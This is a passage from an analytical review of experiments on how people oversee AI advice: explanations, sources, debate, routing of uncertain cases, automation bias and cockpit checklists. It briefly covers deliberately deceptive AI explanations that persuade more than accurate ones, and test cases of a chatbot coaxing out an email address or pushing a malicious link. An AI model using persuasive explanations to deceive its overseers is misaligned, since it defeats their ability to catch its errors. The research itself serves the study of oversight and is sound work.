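If both effects stayed at these sizes, the benefit and harm of explanations would cancel out for an AI that was right 4.9 / (6.3 + 4.9) of the time, or about 44%. Few people would use an AI that inaccurate, so by this calculation explanations are nearly always worthwhile.

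The calculation treats a point gained and a point lost as equally important. Suppose instead that a point lost on wrong advice matters *k* times as much as a point gained on right advice, perhaps because the AI's mistakes tend to involve dangerous drugs. The break-even accuracy is then 4.9*k* / (6.3 + 4.9*k*):

| Relative importance of a point lost on wrong advice (*k*) | Break-even accuracy of the AI |
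|---|---|
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 61% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 10 | 89% |

For the AI in this experiment, explanations would stop being worthwhile once *k* passed about 3.5. An organisation that sends people only the cases where its AI is unsure should use the AI's accuracy on those cases, which is probably lower than its overall accuracy.

However, the effects would probably change with the AI's accuracy. People who knew that an AI was right only 44% of the time would presumably give its arguments less weight. A much better AI would make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to spot. The experiment tested only one level of accuracy, so it can't show the net effect of these changes.

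The average also hides large differences between students. Khanna and colleagues grouped them by how accurate their first answers were and how certain they were. Students who were able but unsure lost the most from explanations of wrong advice, falling from 22.4% to 10.0%. They gained only 3.6 points when the advice was right, for a net loss of 0.7 points. Their break-even accuracy was about 78%, higher than the AI's. Weaker students who felt sure of themselves gained 14.9 points from explanations of right advice and lost 3.7 from explanations of wrong advice, for a net gain of 9.9 points.

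Able students' belief in the right drug could fall further because it started higher. The result is worrying because able students who were unsure had good reason to listen to an adviser. However, it came from an exploratory analysis of small groups, and in a regression the difference in harm between abler and weaker students was not statistically significant.

Khanna and colleagues conclude that explanations should be shown only to less able doctors. They estimate that this would produce a gain of 4.7 points, against 3.3 from showing explanations to everyone. But 4.7 points is the gain among the half who would receive explanations. The other half would gain nothing, so the average gain would be about 2.3 points, which is worse than explaining to everyone. They make the same mistake in estimating the gain from showing explanations only when the AI is confident, which would apply to 52% of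 cases. The AI was right in 74.4% of those cases, so its confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Their data support withholding explanations only from people who are able and unsure, and an employer would struggle to identify them.

### Sources and contradictions

The medical students could consult only the case and their own knowledge, but Kim and colleagues gave some participants links to sources. Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. An AI called "Theta" answered each question first. The researchers had prepared its responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine, to control whether the answer was right and whether it came with an explanation, sources or both.

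| Theta's response | Participants correct when Theta was right | Participants correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Without sources, the pattern resembled the one among the medical students, with a gain of 11.0 points and a loss of 4.6. Sources alone helped in both cases. Adding an explanation to the sources removed most of their benefit when Theta was wrong.

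Participants' low scores when Theta gave wrong answers may partly reflect the difficulty of the questions. Kim and colleagues deliberately used questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answer often seemed more plausible from the start. The main experiment had no group that answered without Theta, so it couldn't measure how much of the failure was due to Theta.

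The sources helped even though most people never opened them. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link, while 45 clicked at least one every time they had the chance. Some participants wrote that they took the presence of links as a sign of credibility. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources and did not open them. People chose whether to click, so the difference may partly reflect who was more careful. Most of those who clicked still got the answer wrong, although the sources were generally accurate and relevant. As in AutoCAMS, people did not always use the raw data they opened.

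If explanations do harm by giving people a reason to stop checking early, they should reduce clicking on sources. Clicking dropped only slightly with explanations, from 28.2% to 25.0% when Theta was right and from 27.9% to 22.1% when it was wrong, and the overall effect was just short of statistical significance. Saving effort may account for some of the harm, but most participants didn't check sources even without an explanation.

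Three of the 12 explanations of wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of the explanations of right answers did. On the question about Brazil, for example, Theta answered "yes" but then put Brazil's population at about 213 million and South America's at about 430 million, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants got the answer right 30.3% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 16.7% of the time when it did not.

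A visibly flawed explanation misled fewer people than a plausible one, but about 70% still agreed with an answer that the AI's own figures contradicted. The comparison rests on only three questions, and the researchers did not choose which explanations would contain a contradiction, so those questions may have differed in other ways. The contradictions were in short texts that required no special knowledge, and people would probably miss more of them in a long technical answer.

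### Reasons that are hard to check

People can look up most factual claims, but not whether a project is promising. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment on real judgments of this kind, in which 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on 48 entries to a health innovation competition. Some worked alone, some saw an AI's recommendation, and some also saw its reasons. Evaluators with AI support were 19% more likely to side with the AI.

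An earlier version of the paper, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, in *The Narrative AI Advantage*, separates two kinds of criteria. Some were factual, such as whether the project had at least reached the prototype stage. Others were matters of opinion, such as whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time. When the AI recommended rejecting an entry, evaluators still passed it this often:

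| AI's grounds for rejection | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 40.7% | 17.8% | 21.1% |
| Opinion | 76.3% | 56.0% | 44.5% |

The AI's reasons made no significant difference on factual questions, but they made evaluators considerably more likely to follow the AI on matters of opinion. The 72 experts among the evaluators reacted much like the others. An evaluator who doubts the AI's claim that a project has no prototype can look for one in the application. But nothing in it settles whether the project deserves a reviewer's time, so the evaluator has no raw data to check the AI's argument against.

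Evaluators who followed the AI in this experiment were not necessarily wrong, because nobody knows which entries deserved to go through. The closest substitute is outside judges' ratings of the entries' quality, and the two versions of the paper report different results for these ratings. In the newer version, evaluators with either kind of AI support chose better than those working alone, and adding reasons brought no further improvement. In the earlier version, evaluators who saw only the recommendation chose better than both other groups. In both versions, the reasons made people more likely to follow the AI without improving their choices.

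Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found the same combination in a task with right answers. They asked 320 people to predict, from a table of facts, whether a student had passed a course or whether an adult earned more than a certain amount. GPT-4o predicted first and was right roughly 70% of the time. One group saw only its prediction. Three others also saw an explanation, which the researchers had asked GPT-4o to write in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

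Neutral explanations raised people's reliance on the AI the most, and extremely persuasive ones had less effect. The researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to increase reliance and make people's predictions less accurate, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance was on the AI's wrong predictions. This may be partly because people were already following most of the right ones, which left less room for an increase.

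The extreme explanations contained exaggerated and manipulative language, which could have made readers suspicious. In terms of the persuasiveness model, forceful writing may lower the perceived quality of an argument. If so, a reasonable-sounding explanation is more likely to mislead overseers than an obviously exaggerated one.

In all of these experiments, the AI argued for its own answers, some of which happened to be wrong. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested deliberately deceptive explanations and found, according to Marusich and colleagues, that these can be more persuasive than accurate explanations or no explanation. An explanation of an honest mistake may include clues to the error, such as the population figures for Brazil, that an explanation designed to mislead would omit. Experiments with honest mistakes may therefore underestimate the harm that deliberate deception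 could do.

### Wrong reasons for right answers

An AI can also give a bad explanation of a right answer. In *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024), 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Three of the four groups saw advice from GPT-4o, and the analysis covered cases where this advice was right. One of these groups also saw explanations that matched the advice, and another saw explanations that did not, such as one that attributed Art Deco features to an Art Nouveau building. Afterwards, everyone classified six more buildings without help.

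| Support | Correct with support | Correct afterwards, without support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Advice only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Advice and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Advice and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

These results help to answer a question left open by the experiment with medical students, which is whether explanations work only by making an AI seem competent. People who saw wrong explanations did significantly worse than people who saw right ones, and no better than people who saw none. If explanations worked only that way, wrong ones should have made people accept the right advice about as readily as right ones did. So at least some participants were paying attention to what the explanations said. They could notice a mismatch because they could open a description of the three styles at any time.

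Spitzer and colleagues also report that people given wrong explanations were the most likely to reject correct advice. They interpret this as over-reliance, but rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. A bad explanation can make people trust a correct answer less than they should.

Accepting correct advice despite a wrong explanation can do harm that is harder to see, because the person may learn a false rule. When participants described the three styles at the end, those who had seen wrong explanations scored 54.6%, compared with 62.4% for those who had seen only advice. The participants who had seen wrong explanations did no better than people who had never had AI support. In the later classification task, however, they did better than people without AI support, and the gap of about nine points between those who had seen right explanations and those who had seen wrong ones was only weakly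 significant. The evidence that wrong explanations leave people less able to do the task is therefore weaker than the paper suggests.

An employer who audits only final decisions would not notice any of this, because the decisions were mostly right. The damage would appear later, if the overseer applied the false rule to a case the AI got wrong.

### Explanations that make checking cheap

Not all experiments find that explanations of wrong answers do harm. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023), cited by Spitzer and colleagues, argued that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the benefit. In their experiments, people looked for the way out of a maze with help from an AI, and explanations reduced over-reliance when they made the answer easier to check. If the AI only names an exit, the person has to solve the maze to check it, but if the AI also draws a route, the person only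 has to see whether it runs through a wall.

This result fits the theory that people save effort, and it is hard to reconcile with the view that explanations always make an AI more persuasive. It also suggests that the medical explanations failed because they gave students more reasons to believe the answer but no quick way to test it. A student who doubted that a statin was the right choice still had to know, or work out, which drug the guidelines preferred.

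How far the finding extends beyond mazes is uncertain. Checking a drawn route takes no special knowledge, but checking the explanation of a medical decision can take as much knowledge as the decision itself. This would limit the remedy for decisions that people can't easily make alone, which are the ones they are most likely to need an AI's help with.

An easy check helps only if people make it. Dividing 213 million by 430 million takes a few seconds, yet most people who saw those figures in similar self-contradicting answers did not act on the contradiction. A wall across a drawn route is easier to notice because the person is already looking at the route, but people reading a paragraph that supports a confident "yes" may not realise that it contains anything to check.

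### Experts who abandon a correct judgment

Most of these participants were students or members of the public. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 pathology experts, more than half with over 15 years of experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, they repeated the task on the same images with an AI that displayed its own estimate, marked the cells it had detected and showed examples to explain its reasoning.

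The researchers counted errors using a threshold of 25% tumour cells, the minimum for a common genetic test. An expert's estimate counted as right if it fell on the same side of the threshold as the true value. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI support, experts abandoned a correct first judgment for wrong AI advice. In 29, right advice led them to correct a mistake.

Rosbach and colleagues describe the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of about 7%. That is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had been wrong from the start, which could not have produced this kind of error. The share must have been higher among cases in which a correct expert received wrong advice, so the 7% is not an expert's chance of giving in to a wrong AI.

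On this measure, the experts lost slightly more right answers by using the AI than they gained. But their estimates were closer to the true percentage on average. The average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with a ten-second limit. Which result matters more depends on what the estimate is for. If a doctor only needs to know whether a sample qualifies for a genetic test, a closer estimate on the wrong side of the threshold doesn't help.

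In a statistical model of the experts' final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44, so they did not simply copy the AI. More experienced experts relied on the AI less. Under time pressure, the AI's weight rose from 0.41 to 0.48, but experts abandoned correct judgments equally often with and without the time limit, in 19 of 280 estimates in each condition. Their errors in those cases were larger with the limit, though 19 cases are too few to be sure of the difference.

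Nobody in this experiment estimated the images twice without AI. Experts often disagree about tumour percentages, and the same expert might well give a different answer two weeks later. Some of the 38 changes that matched the AI's mistake could therefore be ordinary variation, and so could some of the 29 corrections. All of the experts also saw the AI's explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the percentage alone would have misled them less.

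## Experiments with people checking AI outputs

In Google DeepMind experiments by Jain and colleagues, people rated a set of difficult sentences that an AI fact-checker had misjudged. Those who worked without the fact-checker were right 61.5% of the time, while those who saw its reasoning and verdict were right only about 45% of the time. Jain and colleagues also found a way of presenting the fact-checker's work that did not reduce accuracy on these sentences, but the benefit of that display disappeared once the raters had more practice.

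### The fact-checker and the routing rule

The researchers built the fact-checker by training Gemini 1.5 Pro on examples that skilled raters had worked through by hand. It processes each sentence as follows:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for evidence for and against each claim.
3. It selects the most relevant quotations, which must match the search results word for word.
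4. It explains whether the evidence supports each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on the whole sentence, which counts as accurate only if every claim in it does.

The researchers ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs and took the majority verdict. They used the share of runs that agreed with the majority as a confidence score, which predicted accuracy fairly well.

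The 280 sentences with a score of 62% or less went to people. The AI was right about 92% of the time on the rest, more often than the raters, so sending those to people too would have lowered accuracy. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it gave some of the best results on these same sentences, so the gain from routing described earlier might be slightly smaller on new ones.

### Nine displays

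The next experiment tested what to show the people who receive the difficult sentences. It had ten groups of about 72 people each. One group worked without the fact-checker but could search the web. Another saw only the web search results, and a third saw only those results and the selected quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence score, some with quotations and some without. The last group saw two complete reports on each sentence, one arguing that it was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. The researchers warned all nine assisted groups that the AI could be wrong.

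| Display | All 280 sentences | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |
| Two opposed reports | 64.9% | No significant change | No significant change |

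(The 45% is a calculation from the other figures in its row and the AI's 60.5% accuracy on these sentences.)

Quotations without the AI's conclusions were the only display that significantly improved accuracy over the whole set. Showing reasoning and a verdict together helped most when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, people did much worse than those working unaided, which meets the strictest test of over-reliance. The overall figures don't show this, because the group that saw both did slightly better on average than the unaided group.

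It is less clear which part of the display caused the harm. When the AI was wrong, people who saw a verdict with a confidence score did significantly worse than the baseline, even without any reasoning. People who saw only a verdict, or reasoning without a verdict, also did worse, but not significantly. At least one of these differences was very close to significant, so the experiment does not establish that either display is safe.

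In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), Si, Goyal and colleagues asked 80 people to judge claims that other people had written to be deceptive. ChatGPT judged 78% of the claims correctly.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 61% | 49% |
| Passages from Wikipedia | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation and verdict | 87% | 35% |

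Each group had only 16 people, so these figures are imprecise, and the unaided group had less to work with than DeepMind's unaided group. Still, two teams using different AIs and claims both found that evidence alone helped people when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, while an explanation with a verdict helped more when the AI was right but did harm when it was wrong. Showing people both the passages and the explanation reduced over-reliance, but people who saw both were no more accurate overall than those who saw only the passages.

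### Why the quotations helped

Jain and colleagues suggest that the AI fact-checker may have found good evidence even when it drew the wrong conclusion. They sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was correct, so a sentence could count as an AI error even if every quotation was sound. A reader who saw the same quotations without the verdict could reach the right answer.

If this is what happened, the result is about poor reasoning from good evidence. It applies less to an AI that finds bad evidence, or one that finds contrary evidence and leaves it out. A rater who reads only the quotations also still relies on the AI to choose what to search for and what to quote, so the quotations are not quite raw data like a gauge reading.

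Saving effort can't explain the benefit, because all nine displays made people slower than the unaided group. People who saw only search results were the slowest. In the experiment by Si and colleagues, people took about one minute per claim with explanations and two and a half minutes with passages. An employer who measures raters by output would therefore be tempted to choose explanations, even though they cause more over-reliance.

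Having the quotations already on the screen may have mattered. Most participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened a link to a source. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) reports similar behaviour among AI chatbot users. ChatGPT users checked references the most, hovering over them about 22% and clicking on them about 12% of the time, yet satisfaction with most of the chatbots was high. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with evidence they could open within the page.

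People who check an AI's sources tend to trust its answers less, according to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025). This is only a correlation. Checking may have exposed problems, or people may have checked answers they already doubted.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) describes an experiment in which people checked an AI's answers against a document. People accepted more answers and missed more errors when they also had an AI-written explanation than when they had only the document, and they accepted fewer answers when they also had retrieved passages. But when the answer was a list or a summary, people with either kind of help scored slightly lower than people with the document alone. One possible reason is that people can use a passage to confirm what a summary includes but not to find what it leaves out.

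### Two opposed arguments

The opposed reports in the DeepMind experiment did not cause over-reliance, but they did not help people recognise correct verdicts either. Perhaps people ignored them. They contained twice as much text as the next-longest display, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

Debates in which the two sides answer each other have had better results. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Two copies of GPT-4o used sources to argue opposite sides over three rounds, and the person could question either one. People's accuracy rose from 63.2% before the debate to 70.1% after it. With a single AI adviser, it went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

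The single adviser had a handicap, however, because the researchers assigned it the wrong side about half the time. Their detailed results make it possible to separate the two cases. When the adviser argued for the truth, people's accuracy rose from about 62% to 84%. When it argued against the truth, their accuracy fell from about 61% to 37%. If people responded in the same way to a more reliable adviser, one that was right about 70% of the time would do as well as the debate:

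0.70 × 84 + 0.30 × 37 ≈ 70%

Above that level, the single adviser would do better. The DeepMind fact-checker was right on 87.7% of all sentences but on only 60.5% of those sent to people. By this rough calculation, a debate would be a poor choice for the whole set but reasonable for the difficult sentences, provided that raters read it.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also found that debate helped people judge statements about unfamiliar technologies. Participants' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, but did not improve with a single adviser. The gain from debate is probably smaller than it looks, because each question had two possible answers, so guessing alone would be expected to raise accuracy from 41.3% to 50%.

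### Practice and pay

Jain and colleagues repeated that condition with 264 people and about six ratings per sentence to find out how much the quotations could add to routing. The majority vote was right on 84.5% of the 280 sentences. Combining these votes with the AI's verdicts on the other sentences gave overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for routing to unaided people and 87.7% for the AI alone.

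Practice may explain some of the last two percentage points. The repeat was open to people who had taken part before, while the 89.3% came from the first wave of raters. In a later wave, with a more experienced pool, routing to unaided people reached 90.3% despite fewer votes per sentence. Compared with that later wave, the quotations would appear to add about one point.

The later wave also retested the displays. Unaided raters now averaged 74.1% accuracy on the difficult sentences, up from 67.3%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference. The full display, with quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence score, reduced accuracy to 70.0%.

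We would expect this if better raters have less to gain from an AI's right answers and more to lose from its wrong ones. It also means that a display that passes a test with new raters could do harm a few months later. But the experiment compared waves drawn from the same pool and did not follow individuals as they learned, so part of the improvement could have come from weaker raters dropping out.

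The researchers also tried paying for accuracy. Raters who got at least 80% of their answers right could double their hourly pay. On sentences that the AI got wrong, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1%, a barely significant difference. But among raters offered the bonus, those who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still did much worse on these sentences than those who worked alone.

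The bonus may therefore have made people try harder without stopping a bad argument from misleading them. In the check-or-accept formula, a bonus raises the loss *L* from a missed error, but extra checking does little good if the explanation has reduced *d*, the chance that a check finds the error. The result fits poorly with the view that these raters followed the AI mainly to save effort, although the bonus may have been too small or too hard to earn to test that view well.

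### When routing has little to offer

DeepMind's routing worked because people were better than the AI on the sentences where it was unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu and colleagues looked for the same advantage across a wider range of questions, including reading comprehension, graduate-level science, factual research and the detection of deceptive AI behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, while the majority vote among people was correct on 49.9%.

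People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect routing rule could have reached only about 78% accuracy. The best real rule reached 69.3%, an improvement of 0.4 points, which the study was far too small to distinguish from chance.

The AI's confidence was a poor guide to where people could help. On the deception questions, it was no better than chance at separating the AI's right answers from its wrong ones. On the general set of low-confidence questions, it did identify cases that were hard for the AI, but these were even harder for people: unaided individuals answered 28.4% correctly, compared with 37.7% for the AI. The AI's uncertainty alone is therefore not enough reason to send a question to a person, who must also be likely to do better.

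Routing cases by type of threat might work better for deception than routing them by confidence. People were good at noticing when a chatbot tried to coax a researcher's email address out of a user, while the AI was good at noticing suspicious links disguised as educational material. However, the researchers found this pattern by reading the cases afterwards and have not tested it as a routing rule.

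Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the low-confidence questions by showing them the AI's two most likely answers, with a short explanation of each. Individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, barely above the AI's own score. Most of the gain came on questions where the AI's main answer was right. People adopted an AI suggestion 77% of the time on those questions and 61% of the time on questions where its main answer was wrong.

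When the AI was wrong, people did no worse on average than the unaided baseline. But the researchers found 15 questions on which both suggestions were wrong and seemed to have led people away from the right answer, which the unaided majority had given. Some of these were tedious puzzles that a careful person could solve alone. Each majority consisted of only a few people, so some of the reversals could be due to chance.

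In another method, the AI divided each question into smaller ones, sent people those it was unsure about, and assembled the final answer. This helped with some factual questions but failed on every deception question. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI divided the case into ten questions about gardening topics, such as weeds and keeping cats away, and included none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. With this method, people can miss an error because the AI never gives them the relevant question.

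### What a final label leaves out

These studies mostly assess people by their final answers, which don't show whether a rater who accepted a false sentence skipped the quotations, misread them or found the AI's argument more convincing. The AutoCAMS researchers could use their logs to separate some of these possibilities.

Response times are a weak substitute. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports the annotation experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite. Participants checked greenhouse gas emissions figures, supposedly extracted by an AI, against a table from a company report. They spent on average 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 seconds on right ones. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, people who caught a wrong diagnosis slowed down sharply when they read the contradictory data. But the 54-second average combines people who caught the errors with people who missed them,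 so it could hide a similar slowdown among those who caught them.

Final labels are even less informative when an organisation uses them to assess the AI that suggested them. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports an experiment in which 410 people labelled texts on subjective questions. People who saw an AI's suggestions adopted many of them and felt more confident, but worked no faster. Scoring the AI against the resulting labels raised its F1 score, a common measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 on some labels, partly because people had copied its suggestions. Jain and colleagues avoided this problem by taking their reference labels from a separate group of trained fact-checkers.

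In all these experiments, most participants were crowdworkers with little at stake. Professional fact-checkers might resist a bad explanation better, as the practised raters' higher unaided scores suggest, or it might lower their accuracy more because they would probably start from a higher level. The DeepMind sentences came from Gemini's answers in late 2023 and early 2024. A newer model's mistakes are probably rarer and harder to find, so the raters' unaided accuracy and the effect of each display could be different today.

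### The pilot's gauges and the rater's sources

People in the cockpit and process-control experiments could usually do the task without the aid. Many of the people checking AI could not:

| Experiment and type of failure | Avoided the error without the aid | Avoided it with the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Skitka's flying task, aid silent | 97% | 59% |
| AutoCAMS, first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, wrong diagnosis | 93% | 57% |
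| Jain and colleagues, wrong verdict with reasoning and quotations | 61.5% | About 45% |
| Xu and colleagues, main answer wrong, two suggestions shown | 19.3% | 24.6% |

The aid did the most damage where people were most capable without it, though the tasks differ too much for a precise comparison. This is partly because someone who would have got the answer wrong anyway can't do much worse by following a wrong AI. The lack of average harm in the last row is therefore not very reassuring. The baseline in that row was also not fully unaided, because participants could use the web and other AI tools as long as they didn't rely on AI alone.

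Sending people back to the raw data would help pilots much more than people checking AI outputs. If this remedy worked perfectly, Skitka's students would return to catching about 97% of the events that the aid missed. DeepMind's first raters would return to only 61.5% accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong. Out of every 100 difficult sentences, an unaided rater would correct about 24 of the AI's 40 errors but introduce about 17 new ones in sentences that the AI got right. This is still a net gain, but much smaller than the gain a pilot gets from a reliable gauge.

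The rater's sources also need more interpretation than a pilot's gauges. A pilot knows which engine a gauge belongs to and what a normal reading is, but a rater has to decide whether to believe a source and whether it addresses the claim. Even the reference labels in the DeepMind study were the majority vote of three trained people.

The emissions task is closer to working in a cockpit, because the table with the right figure was on the same screen as the AI's answer. Beck and colleagues found that people caught 82% of errors such as mixed-up digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to apply the definition of a valid figure, which was also on the screen. The study had no group working without the AI, so we can't tell how many errors people missed because of its suggestion. But seeing the raw data was evidently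 not enough for people who didn't know how to interpret them.

People may gain some of that knowledge through practice. DeepMind's unaided raters improved by 6.8 points on the difficult sentences between the second and third waves, slightly more than the 6.0 points that quotations had added for the less practised group.

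## Tests of prompts, checklists, training and accountability

Reminding people to check takes much less time than giving them practice. Skitka tested reminders and training on 144 students. The reminders had no effect, but students who learned about automation bias followed fewer of the automated aid's false instructions.

### Reminders, orders and lessons

The students did the same flying task as in Skitka's other experiment. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest in pairs, which made 96 crews. Over four simulated flights, the aid failed to announce six events and gave six false instructions. Half of the crews saw the word "Verify" beside each of the aid's instructions. Before the flights, each crew received one of three kinds of training:

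| What crews learned | False instructions followed, of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid against the instruments | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| They must check every instruction, and people tend to make omission and commission errors with aids like this one | 2.59 |

An order to check and a lesson about errors seem to help when given together, but Skitka's experiment can't show how much each contributes. She concluded that the lesson worked and the order did not, which is a stronger claim than her figures support. Crews who had the lesson also had the order, so the effect of the lesson itself is the gap of 0.72 between the last two rows. With about 32 crews in each group and results as varied as hers, a gap of that size could well be chance, though the gap of 1.25 between the first and last rows probably isn't.

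Even crews who had both still followed 43% of the false instructions, and no kind of training significantly reduced the number of events they missed. One possible reason is that a false instruction gives people a cue to check. When the aid gives no alert, they can catch the problem only by watching the gauges constantly, and training doesn't make that easier. Someone checking an AI's answer is in a similar position, because they can look up each claim in it, but nothing on the page points to a claim it leaves out.

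The "Verify" prompt may have failed because it appeared beside both right and wrong instructions. A student who followed it would mostly have found that the aid was right, and so would have had little reason to keep checking. The notice under a chatbot's answers that AI can make mistakes has the same weakness, because it appears whether or not the answer is right.

Skitka's colleagues at NASA Ames ran a companion experiment with professional pilots, who flew a simulator in two-person crews. The pilots made the same kinds of error, and neither training nor prompts had a measurable effect. Perhaps, like the pilots in the fire-warning study, they already knew the rule. Or the training may have helped a little and the experiment missed it, because a simulated flight has room for only a few staged failures.

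Parasuraman and Manzey's summary, that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias, is therefore right if "prevent" means "eliminate", but some training does help. The students' errors fell by about a third, and in AutoCAMS, people who had seen the aid fail once made far fewer errors than people who had only heard that it could. The evidence is worse for professionals, who are the people employers would train.

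The European Union's AI Act requires overseers to remain aware of their tendency to over-rely on AI, which is fairly close to what Skitka's lesson taught. Her evidence suggests that this awareness might lead overseers to approve fewer of an AI's errors, but would do little to help them notice problems the AI does not mention.

There is less evidence on warnings and lessons for people who check AI. The DeepMind raters and the medical students were all warned that the AI could be wrong, and wrong answers with explanations still misled them. But neither experiment had a group without a warning, so the warnings may have helped somewhat. *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026) cites a more encouraging study by Banker and Khetani (2019), in which shoppers followed an algorithm's recommendations even when better products were available, but educating them made them less likely to do so.

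None of the AI experiments described so far taught only some overseers about omission and commission errors, so their results can't be compared directly with Skitka's. Such training might also help less with AI, because an AI's answer is usually harder to check than a gauge.

### What a cockpit checklist does

A checklist is more specific than a reminder because it names which instrument to check and when. Typically, one pilot reads out an item, and the other looks at the switch or gauge and answers with its setting. Crews run through checklists before each stage of a flight and after something fails. US rules require airlines to design these procedures so that crews don't have to rely on memory. Myers (2016), in *Commercial Aircraft Electronic Checklists*, traces the practice to 1935, when an early version of the B-17 bomber crashed shortly after take-off because its pilots had not released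 a new locking mechanism.

Researchers long neglected the checklist despite its importance. In *Cockpit Checklists*, Degani and Wiener (1993) studied how airline crews used checklists and noted that accident investigators often blamed crews for using them badly or not at all. Myers cites a US government count of 37 major accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which improper use of a checklist was a cause or a contributing factor. Like other accident figures, this count leaves out the flights that went well, but it shows, as Berman's observations did, that having a checklist does not ensure that crews use it properly.

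### Checklists that do the looking

Electronic checklists were meant to solve some of these problems by keeping track of skipped items. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, compared two designs with a paper list in a NASA simulator. One design required the crew to acknowledge each item. The other sensed the state of the aircraft and marked completed items automatically. Twelve crews from a major airline flew a routine four-leg trip.

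*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) reports the engine-shutdown result mentioned earlier, apparently from the same simulation. 75% of crews with the automatic checklist shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with the paper checklist.

These percentages probably represent very few crews. If the researchers divided the twelve crews evenly among the three lists, each group had four, and the percentages compare three crews with one. Even if the lists made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in favour of paper about a quarter of the time. The experiment therefore illustrates a danger better than it measures its size.

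The same researchers also compared crews who worked from memory with crews who worked from the list. They concluded that working from memory and relying on an automatic list both discourage crews from gathering information, because in each case the crew can move on to the next step without looking at the instrument. A paper list helps because it makes the crew look. When an automatic list checks the instrument instead, its display can become one more output that nobody checks against raw data.

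Boeing's evidence, by contrast, favors electronic checklists. Myers cites an unpublished simulator study in which the company found 46% fewer errors with electronic checklists than with paper ones. Boeing also analyzed accidents between 1978 and 2001 and concluded that the most advanced type of electronic checklist could have prevented 19 of them. The company had a commercial interest in these results, but they are plausible because its checklist makes pilots complete steps in sequence and, for some steps, uses sensors to stop them from continuing until the step is done. Boorman (2001), describing the system's development at Boeing, writes that the designers wanted to prevent the errors associated with paper without introducing new ones. Myers is less sure that they succeeded, and warns that pilots can come to depend on the automation and lose track of the aircraft's state.

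The two sets of findings mostly concern different errors, so they need not conflict. Boeing wanted to stop pilots from skipping a step, losing their place or misreading an item. A sensor can often detect whether a pilot has moved a switch, but diagnosing which engine has failed depends on comparing several instruments that may give conflicting readings.

A checklist also can't help a crew that has picked the wrong one. Burian, writing about emergency checklists, gives the example of an engine that has stopped, causing an alert for low oil pressure. The alert can lead the crew to run the checklist for low oil pressure, and they may carry out every step correctly without dealing with the stopped engine. Instructors have often seen crews choose the wrong checklist in this way during simulator training.

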